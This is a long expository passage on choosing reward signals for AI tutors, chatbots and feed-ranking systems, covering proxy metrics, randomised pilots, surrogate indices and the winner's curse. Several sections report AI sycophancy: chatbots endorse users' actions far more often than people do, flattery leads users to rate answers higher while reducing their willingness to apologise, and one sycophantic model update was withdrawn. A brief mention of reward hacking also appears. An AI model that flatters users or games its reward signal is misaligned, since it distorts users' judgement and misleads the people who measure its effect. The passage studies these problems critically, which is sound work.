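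Real-world results are less ambiguous but still need interpretation. Cursor reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) after its agent became the default. A merged pull request is closer to useful work than an accepted suggestion, because someone decided to make the change part of the product. But splitting the same work into smaller changes would also raise the number. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with the coding agent Claude Code. The paper points out that a high merge rate doesn't show whether code quality declines over the following months.

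## Which signal should be believed when they disagree?

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report when asked (as in a rating), from *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what people do (such as clicking or returning). The two often conflict, and either can conflict with the target outcome. Researchers can detect these conflicts only if they measure more than one of the three in the same people.

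### Feeling of learning and learning

Universities often judge teaching by asking students about it. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested how well such answers track what students learn in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture, while the other tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. In the second class, on a different topic, the groups swapped methods. Both groups received the same handouts and solutions. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test, which one of the researchers had written without seeing the slides.

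In one study, 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active teaching, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. A university that chose between the teaching methods by asking students how much they felt they had learned would pick the worse one, and surveying more students would only make it more confident in that choice.

The likely reason is that a smooth explanation feels like understanding. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures. Once the researchers controlled for how effective students thought the instructor was, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Perceived learning matched test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics, so self-assessment may be least useful for beginners, whom a tutoring program most needs to help.

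The bias varies between settings. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with a similar design, students felt they learned more from the active sessions. They had all finished a first degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a gap in the same direction as the Harvard study, with 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work feeling they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. A designer therefore can't fix the signal by adding a constant to the ratings of every demanding lesson.

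### An AI tutor judged five ways

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a wider range of signals, collected from nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with similar problems. Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes used their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat interface much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which gave hints instead of answers and had the solutions and a list of common mistakes in its instructions. Both ran on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

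| Measure | GPT Base, compared with books and notes | GPT Tutor, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Score on practice problems | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| How much students felt they had learned | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How well they thought the exam had gone | No clear difference | Better |
| Exam time they would give up to have AI help | 2.2 minutes more | 3.7 minutes more |
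| Exam score, without AI | 17% lower | No clear difference |

Practice scores were the most misleading measure, and they are the easiest for a tutoring program to collect. Students with GPT Base often just asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students relying on the tool rather than to its errors, although GPT-4 got the practice problems right only about half the time.

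Students were willing to give up exam time for a tool's help during the exam, even though neither tool had improved their results. This made sense because the help would probably have raised their scores, as it had during practice. Their answers are decent evidence that they found the tool useful, but no evidence that it had taught them anything.

GPT Tutor scored at least slightly higher than GPT Base on all four signals and on the exam, and students spent about two minutes longer per session on it. A school could have used any of these measures to choose the better tutor, but it would have made a serious mistake if it had relied on practice scores to decide whether to offer GPT Base at all. A signal's validity depends on the options being compared as well as on the people who give it.

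### Engagement and stated preferences on social media

Social media has no obvious equivalent of an exam that can show which signal was wrong. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

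Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. Users' stated preferences only slightly favored its tweets over the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political tweets they favored the chronological feed (by 0.18). The engagement feed also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and its tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

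More recent work supports this. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of the same site, now called X. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users built feeds around values they chose, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the engagement ranking.

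Ranking by what people say they want can reduce some of the problems with ranking by engagement, but it has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 tweets per user by that user's stated preferences and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Such a feed could reinforce what people already believe.

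This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained any. The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. The tie-break added a goal that came from neither users' answers nor their clicks.

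Asking about one tweet at a time may also miss part of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about their feeds as a whole, including the balance of perspectives. Someone could say "no" to every article from an opposing perspective and still want a few in their feed.

Signals sometimes conflict less than they seem to. In a two-month experiment (Northwestern, 2026), a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before.

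### A user with two selves

People may keep using something they don't value for the same reason they finish a bowl of crisps they meant to leave alone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mathematically. A user reads a stream of posts, and their reflective self wants some of them and then has had enough. After each post, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants.

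Let q be the probability, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested. Each post is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected number of posts read is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts that the reflective self wanted and the second covers the overrun. The overrun adds to reading time but subtracts from the benefit. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective self wants 10 posts on average and gains 0.5 from each:

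| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Posts read per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

If a company made its posts steadily harder to resist, reading time would rise by half and then drop to zero. On reflection, users can foresee that they would read for too long, so they stop visiting once a visit would do them more harm than good. Reading time therefore peaks at the point where the net benefit of a visit reaches zero.

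Users can also read more because the posts are better. If better content held the reflective self's interest for 13 posts instead of 10, with no pull on the impulsive self, the benefit would be 6.5. The company would see 13 posts per visit, as in the third row of the table, where the benefit is only 2, so it can't use session length to tell the two cases apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose several ways to distinguish them. A company could ask people how long they had meant to stay. It could suggest a break and see whether people leave, since a break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. It could also check whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit. The last two checks use behaviour, so a company doesn't always need a survey when a behavioural signal is misleading.

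Kleinberg and colleagues assume that considered judgement is right rather than proving it. In their model, the reflective self's preferences are by definition the user's "actual" ones, and this self is assumed to know how much it benefits. But the physics students at Harvard had time to reflect and still misjudged what they had learned.

### When approval and return visits are both misleading

Chatbots provide a harder case, because what people say and what they plan to do can agree with each other and still be poor guides. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, which means excessive agreement or flattery. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster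 was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time. (The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, since people's endorsement rate on the Reddit posts was zero.)

The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, but how people react to flattery matters more for choosing a reward. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. They then answered questions on seven-point scales:

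| Measure | Effect of the sycophantic version, in points |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −0.49 |

Rewarding quality ratings would favour the sycophantic version, and so would rewarding return visits, if participants came back as they said they would. Participants often described the sycophantic version as "objective" or "honest". Many raters like being agreed with, which biases the average rating. OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

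How bad this is depends on who was right in each conflict. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, so feeling more justified was an error by that standard. Nobody judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much the flattery reduced willingness to apologise and how much the criticism increased it.

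### Judgement, behaviour or values?

One position is that designers should trust people's considered judgement. Michael Bernstein, senior author of the study Stanford describes, argues that people's values should inform platforms as much as engagement does. This position is most convincing when people can observe the outcome themselves. For example, someone who regrets an evening of scrolling is probably the best authority on that regret. The position is much weaker when the outcome is hidden, as learning was for the physics students. People's answers can also change from one occasion to the next.

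One reason to trust behaviour over survey answers is that people have to give something up to act, while answering a survey takes almost no effort and people may describe who they would like to be. Behavioural data also covers the many users who never answer surveys. But a click takes so little thought that it may reflect only impulse. Cancelling a subscription or setting a daily time limit takes some planning, so it should be better evidence of what someone wants on reflection. Even planned behaviour is a poor guide when people are wrong about the effects of what they choose. The people who intended to return to the flattering chatbot seem to have been unaware of how it was affecting their judgement.

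Data can settle some of these disagreements, but others seem to be about values. The physics students wanted to learn and were mistaken about which class taught them more, so a test could show them their mistake. A user who wants both an exciting feed and a calm evening has made no factual mistake, and no experiment can show which wish should take priority. Users' preferences of either kind also can't settle what matters to other people. The person waiting for an apology never used the chatbot, so a reward built only from users' feedback leaves out that person's interests.

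Data can still narrow a dispute about values. If a less toxic feed is just as enjoyable, as in the Northwestern experiment, people who care about enjoyment and people who care about civility can agree on it.

### Why the target outcome has to come first

Designers must choose a target outcome before they can say which of two signals is better, because a signal is valid only in relation to a target. In the tutoring experiment, practice scores were a good signal of how well students could solve problems with AI at hand, but a misleading signal of how well they could solve them alone. If the target is solving problems with AI, as many people now do at work, GPT Base was a success, with average practice scores of about 42% compared with 28% for books and notes. If the target is solving them alone, GPT Base did harm, with average exam scores of about 27% compared with 32% for books and notes.

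The choice has to be specific. "Wellbeing" is too vague for the self-help programme unless the designers say when and how they will measure it. They should also choose before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick whichever outcome their favourite signal predicts.

The designers must also measure the target outcome, and that measurement has its own errors. If participants report their wellbeing on a five-point scale, those who rate everything generously will give high scores both to the messages and to their own lives. Ratings would then seem to predict wellbeing even if the messages had no effect on it. The best protection is a target measure whose errors have different causes from those of the candidate signals. The Harvard test was such a measure, because a smooth lecture could make students feel they understood static equilibrium, but that feeling wouldn't help them answer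 the questions correctly.

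## How can a preliminary randomised comparison choose the reward?

Once designers have chosen a target outcome and a way to measure it, they can test candidate rewards on a limited number of people before building a system around one of them. They can randomise people among fixed actions, such as different kinds of message, and see which candidate rewards change with the target outcome. Or they can train a separate policy on each candidate reward and randomise people among the policies. Comparing fixed actions takes fewer resources and needs no machine learning, but comparing trained policies more closely matches the designers' decision about which reward to train on.

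### Comparing fixed actions

In the messaging programme, a comparison of fixed actions could go like this:

1. Sort the 20 messages into a few kinds, such as planning exercises, breathing exercises and light-hearted messages.
2. Record everyone's wellbeing at the start, then randomly assign each person to one kind of message for all six weeks.
3. Collect the candidate signals in every arm, including ratings, mood an hour later and completed exercises.
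4. Measure everyone's wellbeing after six weeks, even if they have stopped opening the app.
5. For each pair of arms, compare the treatment effect on each signal with the treatment effect on wellbeing.

Each participant receives only one kind of message throughout, because if they received a mixture, you couldn't tell from a single final wellbeing score which kind had helped. A separate group has to make the choices between kinds of message, since anyone who sees two kinds no longer belongs to a single arm.

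*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* follows the third step. It records how acceptable people find a message in every condition, including those where no bandit learns from the answer. It also records how motivated they feel to exercise.

### Correlation across people and across treatments

It is tempting to skip the experiment and check whether people who give high ratings also have high wellbeing. Suppose half the participants are cheerful by temperament. Cheerful people rate everything highly and also fare better, whichever messages they get:

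| | Average rating, planning exercises | Average rating, jokes | Final wellbeing (0–10), planning exercises | Final wellbeing (0–10), jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful people | 4.0 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Less cheerful people | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Jokes raise ratings by 0.4 points and lower wellbeing by 0.5 points in both kinds of people, even though the correlation between the four groups' average ratings and average wellbeing is 0.84 if the groups are the same size. A policy can choose messages but can't change how cheerful its users are by temperament, so what matters is whether the messages that raise ratings also raise wellbeing.

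Correlation across people is sometimes useful, though. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examined 262 experiments on a consumer platform, with short-term profit as the target and 69 candidate signals. Signals that correlated more strongly with profit across customers also tended to have treatment effects that correlated more strongly with effects on profit. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. Many of the candidates combined measures of browsing and ordering, which lead fairly directly to profit, so the link may well be weaker for ratings and wellbeing. Correlation across people could still help designers draw up a shortlist of signals.

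Even in a randomised comparison, the joke arm can get more cheerful people by chance. Its ratings and wellbeing scores will then both come out too high, and the effects on the two will seem to agree. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that this noise adds to the true covariance of the effects, and they use many experiments to separate the two. Provenzano avoids the problem by randomly splitting each experiment's customers into two halves. He estimates the effect on the signal in one half and the effect on profit in the other, so a chance imbalance in one half can't affect both estimates.

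### What two trials of chatbots found

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions of it, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal or political topics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and completed established mental health questionnaires before and after the four weeks.

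| Comparison | Likeable | Engaging | Helpful | Emotional health after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship-seeking versions against distant ones | +5.4 | +7.4 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Personal topics against political ones | +2.1 | No clear difference | −4.3 | −0.06 SD |
| Memory against no memory | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

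If the target is emotional health, likeability would have been a poor reward. Likeability ratings were higher for the friendship-seeking versions, which did not improve emotional health, and for personal topics, which seem to have done slightly worse than political ones. Mood straight after a conversation would also have been a poor reward, because it was 2.5 points higher with the friendship-seeking versions. Helpfulness ratings matched emotional health in all three comparisons.

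Another trial, however, is evidence against choosing helpfulness. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People found conversations with the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than those with the neutral one, but they ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. A reward based on preferences would also have favoured the sycophantic chatbot, since 54.6% of the 500 other people who tried all three chose to continue with it.

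The two trials had different targets, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that one can conclude little about a signal from a few treatments.

### Why a few actions can't establish the correlation

With two kinds of message, the correlation between the effects on ratings and on wellbeing is always 1 or −1, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. With three kinds, there is a 41% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.8 in either direction, even if the two effects are unrelated (and normally distributed).

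Enrolling more people doesn't solve this, because the number of treatments limits how precise the estimate can be. Suppose a trial were large enough to measure the effects of all 20 messages without error, and it found a correlation of 0.5. The usual 95% interval for the correlation among messages of this sort would still run from 0.07 to 0.77. With five messages, it would run from −0.68 to 0.96.

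Vaccine researchers have the same difficulty when they ask whether antibody levels can stand in for protection against disease. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) compares vaccines from several manufacturers and finds the evidence inconclusive because there are so few independent trials. The relationship would look strong without the trials of Sanofi's vaccine.

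A small pilot can still rule a signal out. If jokes clearly raise ratings and clearly lower wellbeing, ratings are unsafe as a reward for any policy that can choose jokes. A pilot also shows how noisy each signal is, how many people provide it, and whether any message affects wellbeing.

### Weighing alignment against noise

A designer may have to choose between a precise signal loosely related to the target outcome and a noisy one closely related to it. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) combines precision and closeness to the target in a single number, *proxy quality*, which is the correlation, across experiments, between the measured effect on a signal and the true effect on the target outcome.

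Let T be the true effect of an action on the target, S its true effect on the signal, and e the random error in measuring S. T and S vary from one action to another, and their correlation is ρ, the *latent correlation*. An experiment measures S + e, so

proxy quality = corr(T, S + e) = Cov(T, S) / √(Var(T) × (Var(S) + Var(e)))

The error is independent of T, so it adds nothing to the covariance on top. It only increases the variance underneath. Dividing the top and bottom by √(Var(T) × Var(S)) gives

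proxy quality = ρ / √(1 + Var(e)/Var(S))

The ratio Var(e)/Var(S) compares the noise with the real differences between actions. Suppose ratings in the messaging programme have a latent correlation of 0.5 with wellbeing and a noise ratio of 0.25. Whether people complete the exercise has a latent correlation of 0.8 but a noise ratio of 4. Ten times as many people would divide both noise ratios by ten:

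| Signal | Proxy quality | With ten times the sample | Chance of the right direction | With ten times the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45 | 0.5/√1.025 = 0.49 | 65% | 66% |
| Completed exercise | 0.8/√5 = 0.36 | 0.8/√1.4 = 0.68 | 62% | 74% |

Ratings are the better signal in the small experiment, but completed exercises become better once the sample is a little more than twice its original size, and they are better in the large experiment. The last two columns show the chance that the signal and the target move in the same direction, which would be 50% for a useless signal. This calculation uses another formula from Tripuraneni and colleagues, which assumes that effects are normally distributed around zero.

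Real signals can score lower than these invented ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues studied 307 A/B tests of a recommender system. One metric rarely contradicted the long-term target but showed a statistically significant change in only 6% of tests, and its proxy quality was 0.17. Another metric agreed with the target less reliably but changed significantly in 37% of tests, and its proxy quality was 0.26.

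To choose a reward, designers should set the sample size in the formula to the amount of data the learning system will have for each action, not the size of the pilot. A clinic with 200 patients and an app with 20 million users could therefore be right to choose different rewards. Designers can estimate the noise from a small pilot, but not the latent correlation. For that, they need many past experiments or a good theoretical reason to expect the signal and the target to move together.

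### How many people a comparison needs

A common rule gives the number of people required in each arm:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The effect should be the smallest one that would change the designers' decision.

| Effect to detect | Variance | Size of effect | Needed in each arm |
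|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.2 SD rise in wellbeing | 1 | 0.2 | 400 people |
| A 0.1-point rise in a rating with an SD of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,600 people |
| A rise from 40% to 44% in people who do an exercise | 0.24 | 0.04 | 2,400 people |
| A 10% rise in a reaction that people give to 0.1% of messages | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.6 million messages |

The last row shows that rare reactions, such as a thumbs-up, require very large samples. A 10% rise is only one extra reaction per 10,000 messages. Detecting it would take 1.6 million messages per arm, or about 38,000 people at 42 messages each.

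Even that is too few if the same people react more than once, because the rule treats observations as independent. With m observations per person and a correlation of r between any two of them, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. In the earlier breakdown of the programme's ratings, people's baselines accounted for 0.40 of a total variance of 1.44, so r is about 0.28. For someone who rates all 42 messages, the factor is 12.4, and the 42 ratings carry about as much information as 3.4 independent ones. Randomising each message separately would avoid most of this loss, but would make it impossible to link a person's final wellbeing to one kind of message.

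Measuring wellbeing at the start reduces the number of people needed, as it did with mood. If the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes 49% of the variance in the last, so each arm needs about 816 people instead of 1,600. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for starting levels, which helps explain how they could rule out all but very small effects on emotional health (the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD).

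Even very large companies can't measure some targets precisely enough for a pilot to show which signal was right. In Provenzano's experiments, the median arm had 2.25 million customers, yet only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit came from true effects.

### Comparing trained policies

Designers can test candidate rewards directly instead of estimating how strongly each one correlates with wellbeing across every possible message. They train a separate policy on each reward, for example one to maximise ratings and another to maximise completed exercises, and keep everything else the same. They then randomise new participants among the finished policies and compare wellbeing after six weeks. An extra group that receives randomly chosen messages shows whether learning helped at all. This works even with only two or three rewards, because designers only need to find out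 which policy leaves people better off.

The comparison requires more data because each policy needs its own training set, and its result applies only to systems much like the ones tested. Based on the proxy-quality formula, ratings might be the better reward after 4,000 observations but the worse one after 4 million.

Similar policies are also hard to tell apart. Suppose one policy would raise wellbeing by 0.2 SD more than another if they always sent different messages. A trial would then need 400people per arm. If they send the same message on 80% of days and the benefits add up over time, the difference shrinks to 0.04 SD and the trial needs 10,000 people per arm. Designers can check this overlap before recruiting anyone by running both policies on the same records. If the policies nearly always agree, the choice of reward hardly matters, and designers can use the cheaper signal.

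The designers also have to decide whether the policies should keep learning during the trial. Freezing them restricts the comparison to what they have already learned. Letting them continue also tests how quickly a policy learns from each reward, which matters in a programme that lasts only six weeks.

### Three rewards for a video app

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live comparison of this kind at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps had 400 million daily users. One version of its recommender learned from a reward model that combined several goals. Another learned directly from users' behaviour, mainly how long they played each video, and a third version learned from both.

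Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the team compared each play with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length. If someone watched 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and that was longer than 90% of their earlier plays of such videos, the play scored 0.9. The top quarter of plays in each batch received a reward of +1, a video the user marked as disliked received −1, and the team left the rest out of training.

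The results for the main app are changes relative to the company's previous recommender, OneRec-V1:

| Measure | Reward model | User behaviour | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Videos forwarded | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

All three versions also had a new architecture, so their gains over OneRec-V1 don't isolate the effect of the rewards. Only the differences between the columns can be evidence of that effect, but they could also come from the training examples, because the reward model scored recommendations that the system generated for training, while the behavioural reward came from videos that users had seen.

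The team treated time in the app as the most important measure. On that measure, the behavioural reward beat the reward model by 0.03 percentage points, and by 0.05 in a lighter version of the app. The report gives no margins of error for these small differences. If comments had been the main measure, the reward model would have done much better than the behavioural reward.

The measures used to judge the rewards were all forms of engagement, and one of them, time in the app, is closely related to the playing time that the behavioural reward counted. The comparison therefore shows which reward produced more of each kind of engagement, but not which one left users more satisfied. People sometimes play videos they later regret watching, and a test judged on viewing time can't detect that. This weakens the team's argument that rewards from real users avoid reward hacking because they reflect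 real preferences.

Kuaishou then deployed a larger model that used only the behavioural reward. In a separate test where this model handled all of a group's requests, likes rose by 13–15%, but views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 37–45%. Kuaishou would have missed the drop if it had measured only time in the app and likes, which is a good reason to record possible side effects along with the main outcome.

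### Choosing the outcome that judges the rewards

If the outcome used to compare rewards is also one of the rewards, that reward has an unfair advantage. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health messages, a daily helpfulness rating was both the only signal the bandit learned from and the study's primary outcome. A good result would show that the bandit had learned to send messages that people rate as helpful, but not that the messages improved anyone's health.

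Adding other measures helps only if they are closer to the target. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learned from satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day A/B test, it improved both questionnaire satisfaction and viewing time. The rise in viewing time is some evidence that the system hadn't merely learned to get good questionnaire answers. The paper also interprets this rise as "sustained user value", which a week of viewing can't establish.

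*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports longer tests at Pinterest, which ran for three to four weeks. Their measures included the number of people active each day, week and month. These cover a longer period than a click does, but they still measure engagement. The paper describes them as directionally aligned with the rewards it tests.

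Kirk and colleagues' trial shows why duration matters. In the first session, people rated the friendship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the friendship-seeking versions and warmed to the distant ones. A one-day pilot would have greatly exaggerated the advantage. But a longer trial wouldn't have made every signal safe to use as a reward. After a month, people who had used the friendship-seeking versions also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future, with no improvement in their emotional or social health.

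Designers need to follow up people who leave, as well as decide in advance which outcome they will judge by and when they will measure it. Suppose average wellbeing is 6.0 in both arms, but 20% of one arm drops out, and those people average 5.0. The people who remain in that arm average 6.25, so the arm that drove unhappy users away appears 0.25 points better.

### Why the winner's gain is too large

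In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) chose prompts, meaning standing instructions, for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Their system, also called SAGE, uses AI agents to study recent conversations and write new prompts, which clinicians review. In each of eight cycles of about 48 hours, the team compared one to three new prompts with the current one. They excluded any that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, then adopted the remaining prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention. If none showed a gain, they kept the current prompt.

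SAGE selected prompts rather than rewards, but both kinds of selection are subject to the *winner's curse*, in which the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it really is. Suppose three new prompts are exactly as good as the current one, and each measured difference has a standard error of 3 percentage points. At least one will usually look better by luck, and if the errors are independent, the highest measured difference will average about +2.5%. After eight such cycles, the recorded gains would compound to more than 20% without any real improvement.

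On Ash, seven of the eight cycles produced a winner, and multiplying their measured gains gave a 29.4% rise in retention. Only two of the seven were convincing on their own. To correct for the winner's curse, Zhu and colleagues used *shrinkage*, which pulls each measured gain towards the average for all the prompts tested:

adjusted gain = μ + b × (measured gain − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average effect of a new prompt, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and s is the standard error of the particular measurement. If the measurement is precise, b is close to 1 and the gain barely changes. If it is noisy, b is close to 0 and the best guess is that the prompt is about average. From all 19 prompts tested, the team estimated μ at 1.02% and τ at 1.88%. Four of the winners, listed from the noisiest measurement to the most precise, show how the correction works:

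| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | b | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 0.12 | 1.63% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 0.27 | 2.53% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 0.37 | 2.56% |
| 7 | 3.09% | 2.16% | 0.43 | 1.91% |

Shrinkage can also change the order of the estimated gains. The measured gain in cycle 1 was nearly twice that in cycle 7, but it was much less certain, so after shrinkage it is the smaller of the two. When every arm has the same standard error, shrinkage reduces the estimated gains without changing which arm ranks first.

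The adjusted gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A separate simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%. So the improvement in retention is probably real, but less than half as large as in the raw results. The interval is somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats μ and τ as known. The calculation also assumes that the cycles are independent, although some users may have taken part in several. The team kept no group on the original prompt, so it could not measure the total effect directly.

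The safety and sycophancy checks were useful. In cycle 4, the team rejected a prompt that encouraged brief replies because 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt, even though its retention result was acceptable.

None of this shows that Ash's users became less depressed. Zhu and colleagues chose retention because the app records it automatically, whereas symptom questionnaires burden users and many people don't complete them. They also cite evidence that Ash users who engage more show greater improvement in depression, but this correlation across people may arise because those who are recovering find it easier to keep using an app. A prompt that brings more people back the next day might not help them recover. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that retention is a proxy, and that lasting effects on mental health take too long to appear to be used for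 testing each change.

The winner's curse would also affect the messaging programme if its designers compared four rewards and reported the wellbeing gain of the best one. Shrinkage is harder to apply because four results give only a rough estimate of τ. A more dependable check is to run the winning policy again with new participants, alongside the programme's existing messages. Chance in the original trial doesn't affect the new participants' results, so the new estimate is free of this bias, but the repeat trial requires more participants and another six weeks.

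## Can past experiments replace a new comparison?

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests may not need a new one to find out which signal changes along with its target outcome. Medical researchers similarly rely on past data when they use tumour size as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for such a surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment they received must not help us predict the outcome. For example, if tumour size meets Prentice's criterion, a patient on a new drug and a patient on an old one whose tumours shrink to the same size have the same chance of survival. If the new drug also damages the heart, the criterion fails, because patients who take it do worse than we would predict from their tumours.

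### The surrogate index

A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several:

1. Find people whose short-term measures and long-term outcome are both on record. They need not have taken part in an experiment.
2. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures.
3. Use the model to predict the outcome of everyone in the new experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
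4. Compare the average prediction in the two arms.

Suppose that among past participants in the messaging programme, final wellbeing was 0.5 points higher for each extra point of mood in week one, and 0.2 points higher for each exercise they did that week. If a new kind of message raises mood by 0.1 points and leads to one more exercise, the predicted effect on wellbeing is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25 points.

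This estimate is right if three assumptions hold. Assignment to the arms must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for people's characteristics. The short-term measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion (*surrogacy*). The link between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment (*comparability*). Randomisation satisfies the first assumption, but nobody can test the other two without long-term outcomes from the new experiment.

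Athey and colleagues had such outcomes for a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients. They fitted the model to 13,725 people in three other places and checked its predictions against nine years of employment records:

| Estimate of the effect on the employment rate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measured effect over all nine years | 6.4 |
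| Measured effect over the first six quarters | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index based on one quarter | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index based on six quarters | 6.1 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The six-quarter index accounted for this because its model had learned how long early employment usually lasts. But the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year result. Stopping after one quarter would have given a precise estimate that was far too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have already matched long-term results in several studies.

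### How a surrogate can point the wrong way

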